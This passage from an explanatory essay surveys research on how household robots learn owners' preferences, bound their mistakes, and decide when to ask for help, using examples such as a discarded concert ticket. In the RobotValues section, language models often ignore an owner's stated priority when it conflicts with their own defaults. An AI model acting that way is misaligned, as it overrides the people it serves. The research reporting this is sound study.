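The limit on mistakes comes from the volume of the ellipsoid. Step 5 puts back some of what the cut removed, so the volume doesn't halve. Amin and colleagues use a standard result that it shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), which is only about 4.4% with ten features. The volume also has a floor, because no cut can remove an objective whose weights are all within ε/2 of the real ones. The number of cuts that fit between the starting volume and the floor gives the bound:

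mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × log(4√d ÷ ε)

With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065 mistakes.

### Between five mistakes and a thousand

A robot that could choose its own tasks would need far fewer corrections. It could set the task reward so that each choice tested the midpoint of a range, and it could do this for every state at once. Each demonstration would then halve every range, so the number of demonstrations needed to reach a tolerance of ε would grow only as log(1/ε). Four would be enough for a tolerance of 0.1, however many states there were. But each demonstration would include a decision about every state, as if the owner had gone through everything she owns and said what to keep. A household robot also can't set the task reward, because it doesn't control how badly she needs a shelf.

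Amin and colleagues prove that if the robot has to take tasks as they come, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than d × log(1/ε) mistakes, up to a constant factor. For the same ten features and tolerance, d × log(1/ε) is about 23, but with the constants from their proof the guaranteed minimum is five. In the proof, an adversary picks the tasks. Each task tests one feature, and the adversary sets the task reward so that the robot can do little better than guess and is wrong about half the time. Each answer narrows the range for only that feature. Ordinary life is easier, because many tasks repeat and the robot can copy an earlier demonstration.

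Most of the gap between 5 and 1,065 comes from the ellipsoid. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) instead uses cuts through a region's centre of gravity, which, by a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, leave at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. If the robot kept the exact region instead of redrawing an ellipsoid, and acted on the region's centre of gravity, each mistake would remove at least 37% of the region, and the same volume argument would allow at most about 80 mistakes. However, the centre of gravity is much harder to compute. The figure of 1,065 is therefore a guarantee for one convenient method and a poor guide to how many mistakes a robot would actually make.

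These bounds also assume that the person can demonstrate a complete policy. Amin and colleagues extend their result to a person who demonstrates only a single run, starting from the point where the robot went wrong. The robot must then combine the demonstrations from a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

A robot that has stopped making mistakes may still not know what its owner wants, because it may not have had a task where its misunderstanding would cause a mistake. The bound also doesn't count errors smaller than ε, so the robot can keep making those forever.

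Two recent results limit the total shortfall, including small errors. In both, the learner always sees what the person chose after making a proposal, and there is no separate task reward. No single proposal can fall short by more than 2. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total over an unlimited number of rounds is at most about 21d, where d is the number of features, or 208 with ten features. An AI system called Cogentic, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved the main result from a single prompt. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowered the limit to 13√d, or about 41 with ten features, equivalent to about 20 of the worst possible mistakes. No method can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor.

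This guarantee requires the owner to correct every departure from what she would have done, however small. But Cai and colleagues point out that her choice need only be at least as good as the robot's by her own standards. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) notes that if her choice is worse, a cut can remove her real objective from the region.

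### When preferences change

All of these results assume that the person's objective stays the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the objective can change from one round to the next. In each round, the person acts, the robot responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The robot finds out how well its response worked, but not how well another would have worked. Over many rounds, the person has to find informative actions, and the robot has to learn how to interpret them.

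Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned minus what the person and robot actually earned. Finding that best pair can take too much computation, so they aim for 1 − 1/e of its reward, or about 63%.

With their algorithms, the total shortfall from this target after T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. It grows only as T^(1/2) if the person and robot agree beforehand on a code that lets her convey a new policy through a sequence of actions. Over 10,000 rounds, these rates give total shortfalls of 1,000 and 100 before constants, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round. The average shortfall shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing because the person always has a new preference to convey.

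To see why the target is 63%, suppose the owner can signal only by leaving an item on the floor, the desk or a chair, and the robot must give one fixed response to each. The best plan is the set of three responses that together suit as many of her preferences as possible. Computer scientists call finding this set the maximum coverage problem. A simple approach is to pick the response that suits the most preferences, then the one that suits the most of those remaining, and so on. With k picks, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best plan. Less than 1/e of the original gap, or about 37%, is then left, so the picks together suit at least 63% as many preferences as the best plan.

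Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use his result to show that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every assistance game, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. The limit matters for large games, but with three signals and a dozen responses, a robot could check all 1,728 combinations.

The guarantee allows the owner's preferences to change every round, but not in response to what she and the robot do. Without this restriction, no learner can keep up. In a game with three preferences and two signals, an adversary who watches the play can hold the pair to a success rate of one half, even though the best fixed strategies would have succeeded at least two-thirds of the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an owner who starts to value tickets because the robot threw one away. It also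 requires her to follow a learning algorithm of her own that changes her signals rarely enough for the robot to keep up, which few owners would do.

### Corrections by hand and by voice

Most people would sooner grab a robot's arm or tell it to stop than demonstrate a complete policy. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original behaviour when the person let go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat the push as evidence about the person's objective. As a result, their robots performed tasks better and people were more satisfied with them. Under shared control, by contrast, the person can redirect the arm for a moment, but the robot's long-term behaviour stays the same (*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, 2021).

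A robot can also learn from corrections without a list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to give a higher score to the movement a person chose than to slightly altered versions of it. The same network learns from full demonstrations and from rankings of the robot's own attempts.

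Spoken corrections can work immediately. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a robot clearing a table picks up a bowl, hears "that's not trash" and puts it back down. One model looks at the scene and chooses the next step every second, or as soon as the person speaks, and a second model moves the arms. Across three kinds of task, Hi Robot's decisions matched the person's instructions over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. But the correction affects only the task in progress and doesn't update a lasting model of the owner's objective, so she may have to repeat it in later tasks.

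A person can also use speech to tell the robot about a feature it has never considered. The ellipsoid algorithm can't add features, so if none of them describes sentimental value, no number of cuts will find an objective that includes it. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses a language model to edit the list of features after each correction. When the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the laptop, widens the new feature to cover all electronics and drops an irrelevant one about a bowl. In a simple grid world, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the task required only additions, but 0.59 when it required widening an existing feature.

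### When the ticket has already gone

A correction comes after the mistake, and only if the owner notices it. FLEX assumes that she watches what the robot does and sees what is wrong. Amin and colleagues say that a poor policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is poor. That is hard to accept if the robot discards a ticket that she looks for a year later, when her correction can only stop it from discarding others.

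People's interventions are also an imperfect record of what went wrong. Wang (2026) notes in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that the decision to intervene doesn't always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing. The timing of an intervention is still informative. In an analysis of 876 corrections from 120 people, a model trained on what the robot was doing beforehand was good at forecasting corrections. Combining that with how people changed the robot's movement worked well even for people who weren't in the training data.

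The ellipsoid algorithm at least doesn't draw false conclusions from silence, since it makes a cut only after a correction. A robot that treats silence as approval can become too sure that its action was right. Suppose the robot believes there is a 10% chance that its owner values old tickets. It throws one away, and she says nothing. If the robot assumes that she would always notice and complain if she valued the ticket, it lowers the probability to zero. If she would notice only one time in five, the robot should lower it only to about 8%.

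The bounds count the demonstrations a person gives but leave out the attention she spends checking the robot's work. She has to examine the robot's policy in every task to know whether to give a demonstration. Even if the robot makes only 80 mistakes in 10,000 tasks, she has to check its work 10,000 times.

A robot can act in a way that leaves time for a correction. For example, it could pick a ticket up off the floor right away but put it in a box that doesn't go out with the garbage until Friday. The owner could then look through the box on Thursday instead of answering a separate question about each item. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their program asked fewer questions when users could correct it, and the box gives the owner a chance to do that.

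How much the box helps depends on how carefully the owner looks. With the earlier payoffs, she loses 2 if she has to retrieve a ticket and 50 if it is gone for good, and a question costs her 0.5. If she catches a fraction n of the mistakes, a wrong discard loses L = 2n + 50(1 − n) on average. The robot should discard an item without asking when the probability that she values it is below 0.5 ÷ L:

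| Share of mistakes the owner catches | Average loss from a wrong discard | Discard without asking below |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 25% |
| Nine in ten | 6.8 | 7% |
| Half | 26 | 2% |
| None | 50 | 1% |

Missing one mistake in ten cuts the threshold from 25% to 7%, because the few tickets she misses account for most of the loss. The box also doesn't help with immediate damage. If the robot wipes a dusty poster with a wet cloth and the singer's autograph comes off, the owner can only stop it from doing the same to the next poster. For mistakes like that, the robot needs a limit on its errors before it starts work.

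## The case for generalising from a few examples and from other people

A robot can also ask its owner fewer questions if it knows more before it starts. The robot that needed 98 answers about candy wrappers began by assuming that every rate of keeping them was equally likely, although nearly everybody throws them away. The argument for generalising is that most questions are unnecessary because people resemble one another and objects fall into kinds. If an owner keeps her old concert tickets, she probably keeps her theatre tickets too, and the robot shouldn't have to ask about each one.

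### Four questions instead of 98

Suppose other households suggest that people keep 5% of wrapper-like items. The robot can start from a Beta(0.05, 0.95) prior, which acts as if it had already heard 0.05 of a "keep" and 0.95 of a "discard". The prior is weak, because those two numbers add up to only one answer. After n answers of "discard", the probability that the owner values the next wrapper is

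p = 0.05 ÷ (1 + n).

This starts at 5% and falls to 1% after four answers, when the robot can stop asking. The interruptions cost the owner 2 instead of 49.

The 5% average doesn't explain the saving by itself. Three of these priors have the same average but need very different numbers of answers:

| Prior | Average share of wrappers kept | Homes that keep fewer than 1 in 100 | "Discard" answers needed |
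|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the flat prior | 50% | 1% | 98 |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 79% | 4 |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 33% | 40 |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5% | Under 1% | 400 |

Under Beta(5, 95), nearly every home keeps roughly one wrapper in twenty. That is too many for the robot to discard them without asking, and it needs 400 answers to conclude that this home is different. Under Beta(0.05, 0.95), most homes keep almost none and a few keep many, so four answers make it very likely that this home is one that keeps almost none. The robot can therefore learn from a few answers even when people differ, as long as they fall into types that those answers can tell apart.

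A single answer can also shift a weak prior a lot. If the owner's first answer is "keep", p rises to 52.5%, and under the one-step rule the robot leaves every later wrapper on the floor.

### Other people's shelves

Examples of other people's preferences had already improved REVOIR's simulated breakfasts. A more systematic way to use them is collaborative filtering, the method behind film and shopping recommendations, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar tastes. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Robot, Organize my Shelves! Tidying up Objects by Predicting User Preferences*, applied it to tidying. They asked more than 1,200 people online whether they would put pairs of groceries on the same shelf, and scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Each person rated 28 to 36 of the 179 pairs, and the method predicted the rest. Its prediction for pair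 i and person j is

r = μ + b_i + b_j + s_i · t_j

Here μ is the average of all the answers. The term b_i measures how readily people in general put that pair together, which is high for salt and pepper and low for sugar and tuna, and b_j measures how readily this person puts things together. The last term combines three numbers that describe the pair with three that describe the person's tastes, such as whether she groups things by shape or by use. The algorithm learns all these numbers from the answers.

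To learn about a new person, the robot groups pairs that people tend to answer alike and asks about one pair from each group. Eight questions chosen this way were about as useful as twelve random ones. With 20 answers, the method's F-score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.63. Giving everyone the average answer scored only 0.45, and extra questions didn't improve it. Many of the pairs split people into a "yes" camp and a "no" camp, so an average answer didn't represent either camp's view.

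In a test with a real robot, 15 people arranged 17 groceries on shelves. For each run, Abdo and colleagues recreated one person's arrangement with two items missing, and the robot chose the correct shelf for 82% of the missing items. The robot asked no questions, because it used the positions of the other 15 items in place of the person's answers.

### A rule from a few placements

Surveying a thousand people about every kind of object would be expensive, but language models have already learned a lot about how people organise their homes. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a few examples of where a person puts things, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and two dark shirts in the closet. The model summarised these as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and applied the rule to new objects.

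They tested this on 96 written scenarios, with two example placements for each drawer, shelf or other container:

| What the model used | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The examples, without writing a rule | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

General knowledge of how people tidy gave the right answer for fewer than half of the objects, so most of the success came from the owner's examples.

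A real robot using the method put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right container for every object the overhead camera found, so the failures came from seeing and handling the objects. For example, the camera missed 7.5% of the objects. The rules also made recognition easier. An image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when choosing only among the categories in the rule, but 52.3% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the tests.

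A rule can also be too broad. If the robot has seen the owner throw away a receipt, a flyer and an envelope, the rule "paper goes in the bin" fits all three, but a robot following it would also throw away the ticket. Like the PACT score, TidyBot's accuracy figures count every mistake equally.

### The room as the robot finds it

A robot may be able to learn something before anyone gives it an example, by looking for objectives that would explain the state of the room. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a calculation. For each candidate objective θ, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the room's present state, s₀:

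P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

It then chooses the objective that makes the present state most probable, and combines it with the task the owner has given it.

Shah and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds whose relevant features they had listed by hand. In one, the robot had no instructions but could see two apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that the owner wanted apples, so it picked more. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that the owner wanted the train to keep running, and later gave it the remaining battery. Two methods that penalise side effects did neither without being told to, although both avoided breaking a vase.

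The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. The vase had survived because she never went near it, so the robot had no evidence that she cared about it and broke it on the way to its own goal. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and it left the vase intact.

The robot also has to guess how long the owner has been there. If it overestimates, it still learns what to avoid breaking, but it infers that the owner isn't interested in apples, because they seem to have picked only two in a very long time.

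This approach is better suited to preventing damage than to tidying. According to Robohub, an objective inferred from a messy room gives the robot no reason to clean it. Ideally, the robot would notice that this objective conflicts with its task and ask the owner what to do, so the owner would still have to answer some questions. Lindner and Shah later extended the method beyond grid worlds with an algorithm that doesn't have to list every possible history. In a physics simulator, it reproduced a particular skill from a single snapshot.

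### Learning what belongs to whom

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018), Tan, Brawer and Scassellati built a robot that learns ownership rules when people stop it. If it reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must leave this mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

The robot looks for rules that cover what people have forbidden without covering what they have allowed, such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns". If it knows that rule and someone stops it from throwing away a pen, it becomes more confident that somebody owns the pen. For objects that nobody has mentioned, it estimates the owner from the object's position and colour and from who handled it recently.

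In simulations, three people owned 15 of 20 blocks, and the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to. It began with no rules and didn't know who owned what, but it made 6.3 mistakes on average, where a robot that couldn't learn would have made 15.

The user has to decide how sure the robot must be that a rule applies before it obeys. Tan and colleagues give the example of a wallet that the robot is 75% sure belongs to someone. With the ticket payoffs, being just 2% sure would be enough for the robot to hold back. An item can also belong to someone without being valuable. The owner of the ticket also owns the candy wrapper, but she wants only the ticket.

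### What newer systems have added

Newer systems can also decide that an object doesn't belong in the room at all. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, added this option in a system called APOLLO. They compared APOLLO with earlier methods on a test of where 72 people put things. Every object in the test had a place. APOLLO was right 61% of the time, against 44% for a version of TidyBot. The comparison favours APOLLO somewhat, because it learned from five of each person's arrangements and the TidyBot version learned from one.

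APOLLO trains a small model only on the owner's arrangements. It consults a language model only when the small model's two best guesses are nearly tied, which happened for 23% of objects. On its own, the small model scored 59%, the same as a system that used a language model for everything, so a few examples from the owner were about as useful as the language model's general knowledge.

Other researchers are trying to get more from each correction. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), 12 people watched a robot pack an object and then corrected its placement. The robot stored the correction as a relation, such as "3 cm from the fragile object", and applied it again after the other objects had moved. People gave the correction either to a voice agent or to a human expert who steered the arm. The voice agent did about as well as the expert in two of the three kinds of task.

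*PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier system that represents chores with abstract concepts such as fragile objects, and uses a person's past decisions about what to delegate to predict how to handle a new task. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, includes preferences about how the robot moves and which strategy it uses.

### Predicting permissions

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data a software assistant could share while carrying out requests such as booking a flight. Their program predicted these answers by combining collaborative filtering with a language model that read the person's past decisions.

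With no past decisions to go on, the program relied on the person's background and attitudes to AI and privacy, and it was right 66.9% of the time. Approving everything would have been right slightly more often, 69.3% of the time, but would have got every refusal wrong. Past decisions on one to four requests raised the program's accuracy to 77.7%, and a full history raised it to 85.1%. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only 25.9% of the decisions, so people would still have to make the rest themselves.

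These figures also leave out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. Participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once, but the accuracy test used only the "always" and "never" answers. On average, people gave one of those two answers about 45% of the time, so for personal data, at least, they wanted to be asked again in most cases.

### What 85% accuracy is worth

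Sharing data resembles throwing away a ticket, because the owner can't easily take it back. With a full history, the program was right 92.8% of the time when it predicted that the person would approve. If a robot discarded 100 items with that accuracy, it would gain about 93 for tidying and lose 360 for the roughly seven items the owner valued.

An accuracy of 92.8% is well short of the 99% that the ticket payoffs require. An error rate of 7.2% would be acceptable only if the penalty for a mistake were less than about 7, which might be true of putting a shirt in the wrong drawer but not of losing a ticket.

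Using only the high-confidence predictions doesn't solve the problem. The highest accuracy that Wu, Yang and colleagues report for any version of their program is 95.8%, and that version covered only 27.3% of the decisions. Out of 100 decisions, it would save the owner about 26 questions, worth 13 to her, and make one or two errors. She would lose 50 if just one of those errors was a discarded ticket.

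### The owner with unusual tastes

The program's accuracy also varied widely between people. It averaged 69.7% for the 20% of participants whose decisions were hardest to predict, and for one person it was 49.0%, about as good as tossing a coin. This person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home, but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. The program seems to have applied the pattern from one group to the other.

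Other people's choices were also a poorer guide for people who were hard to predict. The collaborative-filtering recommendations given to the language model were 89.5% accurate for this group, compared with 99.5% for the 20% of people who were easiest to predict. The language model tended to follow the recommendations even when they were wrong.

Predictions were most accurate where people agreed. The program was right every time about hobbies and interests, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where people differed much more. A simple default would probably have worked for hobbies, so the owner had more need of the method for payment details, and it helped less there. Old concert tickets are more like payment details, because some people treasure them and others throw them away.

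Collin and Ayub built a second test around ten ways of organising a home, some of them unusual, such as filling every surface or keeping everything within low reach. APOLLO was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for the system that relied entirely on a language model. A language model also invented the households in this test, so real people with unusual habits may be easier or harder to predict.

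In the wrapper example, a prior that saves most owners questions can harm an unusual one. Suppose an owner keeps three wrappers in every hundred because they come from countries she has visited. There is an 89% chance that her first four answers will all be "discard". If they are, the robot will stop asking and lose 0.53 on average for each wrapper it throws away. The robot with the flat prior would probably have found out that she keeps some, because there is only a 5% chance that she would say "discard" 98 times in a row.

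### Values the model brings with it

A language model also has default priorities that may differ from the owner's. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested this with 8,707 household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that favour different values. In one scene, the robot is clearing a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos. Ten vision-language models used in robotics tended to put safety and people's routines first, and less often chose actions that protected privacy.

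Han and colleagues then told the models which value to prioritise. When that value matched a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the value conflicted with the default, the rate fell to 13% to 25%, about the same as choosing at random. Misunderstanding explains only part of this, because even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

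TidyBot's model departed from its defaults much more easily, since a few examples raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 91.2%. But the rule it wrote specified exactly where things should go. If an owner tells a robot to put her privacy first, the robot has to work out what that means for each object, as with the instructions in RobotValues.

Most of the ten models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may follow such instructions better. Han and colleagues also trained one of the smallest models on 70% of the scenes, which raised its accuracy on conflicting instructions in new scenes from 18% to 78%.

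## The case for putting a limit on mistakes before saving questions

Wu, Yang and colleagues' program for predicting data permissions was right 92.8% of the time when it predicted approval, but nobody had decided beforehand whether 92.8% was good enough. A designer can start from the other end, by choosing the highest failure rate the owner will accept, ε, and then asking as few questions as that limit allows:

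minimise the share of decisions on which the robot asks, subject to P(failure) ≤ ε

With a limit on mistakes, the owner doesn't have to say how many questions a lost ticket is worth. The limit also applies before anything has gone wrong, which matters for damage that no correction can undo.

A designer can instead limit the number of questions first and then try to reduce mistakes. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) fixed how often an agent could get help, then looked for the moments when help would be most useful. In a simulated household, help about once per task worked roughly as well as help at every step. This approach would suit an impatient owner, but she would have to accept whatever failure rate resulted from her limit on questions.

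### Conformal prediction

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, enforce the limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Their system, KnowNo, needs N calibration examples, which are situations where a person has already supplied the right action. It works as follows:

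1. A language model lists four possible actions for each situation. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
2. For each calibration example, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability of the right action. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
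4. In a new situation, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the owner has told the robot where 19 items belong, and she accepts a failure rate of 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-highest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. To keep the table short, it has only three options:

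| New item | Discard | Drawer | Desk | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy wrapper | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Discard | Discards it |
| Creased ticket | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | Discard, drawer | Asks |
| Birthday card | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.28 | Drawer, desk | Asks |
| Handwritten set list | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Discard | Discards it |

The method guarantees that the options kept will include the right action at least 90% of the time. If the new item comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than q. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

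If the owner wanted the set list, the robot has made one of the mistakes the limit permits. The birthday card shows a different weakness. The robot asks about it, although neither place would do any harm, because the method accounts only for whether an action is right and not for how much harm a mistake would do.

A stricter limit needs more examples. The ticket payoffs require a failure rate of 1% for discarding without asking, and for that the robot needs at least 99 examples. With fewer, it has to keep every option and ask every time. That is about as many examples as the 98 questions about candy wrappers, but these examples can cover everything in the home.

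The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 examples the robot could have received, and some sets would give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, which gave them a 99% chance of meeting the target with the set they had. Labelling took 1.5 to 4 hours. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

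### How often the robots still asked

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets, but the language model was given only some of these preferences. Ren and colleagues report that with KnowNo, set to a target success rate of 75%, the robot chose the right plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, while a robot that never asked for help completed it in 38%. But the KnowNo robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which relied on the model's own probabilities, needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well.

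In an office kitchen, a mobile robot put objects into drawers or into recycling, compost and landfill bins. It chose the right plan 87% of the time against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of trials. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options on the list, the plans were still right 87% of the time but the robot needed help in 86% of cases. KnowNo can compensate for a poor model only by asking more often, and a robot that always asks can meet any limit on mistakes if the answers are correct.

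In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction determines which to keep. If several different results remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only the option "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to steer the arm.

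Separating the two kinds of help saved physical effort. When the robot had to put a cup in a bin, people intervened for 6% of the movement on average, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its controller disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as a single step of intervention, so these figures barely reflect how tiring the questions were. They also found that asking the vision-language model to reason step by step often made it treat nearly everything as ambiguous, so the robot asked for clarification almost every time.

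In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) solve the constrained problem directly. They trained a model to predict how far a robot's next movement would be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they ran the calibration tasks at every candidate setting and counted the failures. They kept only the settings with so few failures that the result would have been very unlikely if the true failure rate were ε. They then picked the one at which the robot asked for help least often.

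The system met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. For one of the three robot models, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% with it, but the expert supplied the action at 49% of decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. The expert was another trained program, so the test did not measure the burden on a person.

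The targets in these experiments are far looser than a ticket requires. Liu and colleagues accepted failure rates between 20% and 65%. To certify a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence while comparing ten thresholds, their test would need 528 calibration tasks without a single failure. A simulator can supply that many tasks, but in a home the robot would have to try out thresholds that might be unsafe on the owner's belongings.

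### A limit that holds only on average

The robot that discarded all 100 items on a floor without asking was right 90% of the time, so it would meet a 10% limit on failures even though it lost all ten valued items. The guarantee holds only on average over all the items, so the failures can all fall on the few that matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same general point about KnowNo, whose guarantee is marginal (an average over cases).

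The designer could calibrate the robot on tickets separately from wrappers, so that the limit holds for tickets as a group. But a 1% limit would need at least 99 tickets with known answers, and few owners have that many. The limit would also apply only to the average over tickets, so the robot could still make a mistake on the one from the owner's first concert.

The guarantee also depends on the new items coming from the same source as the calibration examples. Suppose a partner moves in who keeps every ticket stub. The old examples no longer represent the household, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies. KnowNo has no step for detecting this change. If the language model is as confident as before that stubs are trash, "discard" will be the only option left, and the robot won't ask the question that would reveal its mistake.

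Learning from the owner's answers causes a similar problem because it changes the robot's behaviour. Liu and colleagues handle this by drawing fresh calibration tasks and choosing a new threshold each time the robot adds corrections to its memory. They prove that the limit then holds through all the updates with the chosen level of confidence. The owner of a household robot would have to supply those fresh examples, which would use up some of the attention that the learning had saved.

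### Admitting ignorance

A stronger guarantee would cover every item. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh defined one in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). For each input, their learner must either make a prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. With high probability, all of its predictions must be within a set tolerance of the correct answer. The fewer times it says "I don't know", the better its performance.

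In the simplest method, the robot keeps a list of every rule the owner might be following. If all the rules agree about an item, the robot acts. If they disagree, it asks the owner and crosses off every rule that doesn't match the answer. Each question removes at least one rule, so a robot that starts with 20 rules asks at most 19 questions.

Ruling out mistakes can take many more questions than limiting them to a few. Suppose the owner keeps tickets for exactly one of 20 bands. In the worst case, a robot that always checks first asks about 19 bands, and she loses 9.5 by answering. A robot that acts first and waits for a correction would make only one mistake, but she would lose a ticket worth 50. With 200 bands, the cautious robot might ask 199 questions, and answering them would be about as bad for her as losing two tickets.

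The right rule also has to be on the list. If the owner keeps tickets for two bands, the robot stops asking after the first "keep" and throws away every ticket for the second band, with no doubt that it is right.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between situations to decide when to ask. By "catastrophe" they mean any harm that nobody can repair, including car crashes and serious medical errors. A lost ticket is a minor example. At each step, the robot either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it for all T steps is the product

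μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

A product penalizes small risks at each step much more than an average does. A robot that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. The robot's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the share of steps on which the robot asks a question to fall to zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

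Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, a robot that rarely asks questions cannot avoid catastrophe, even if its mentor is always safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many groups, where an answer about one group gives no information about the others. Suppose a million items fall into 10,000 groups and the robot asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 groups never get an answer, so the robot has to guess, and it is wrong about roughly 450,000 items. Even if each wrong guess has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the robot will almost certainly cause one.

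Two further assumptions make it possible. One is that the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough for a robot to learn in the ordinary setting, where no single mistake is disastrous. The other is *local generalization*, which means that the right action for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L limits how quickly an answer becomes unreliable as situations grow less alike.

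The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which keeps the number of mistakes low. Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and it asks the mentor if it finds none. This keeps each mistake small. Unlike KnowNo, it also asks at random in familiar situations, so it can find errors it makes confidently. Under both assumptions, total regret and the rate of questions go to zero.

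However, the share of items the robot asks about falls extremely slowly. For T items and n features describing a situation, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten features, that is about 8,000 questions for 10,000 items. The robot would have to handle 10⁴² items before it asked about only one in ten.

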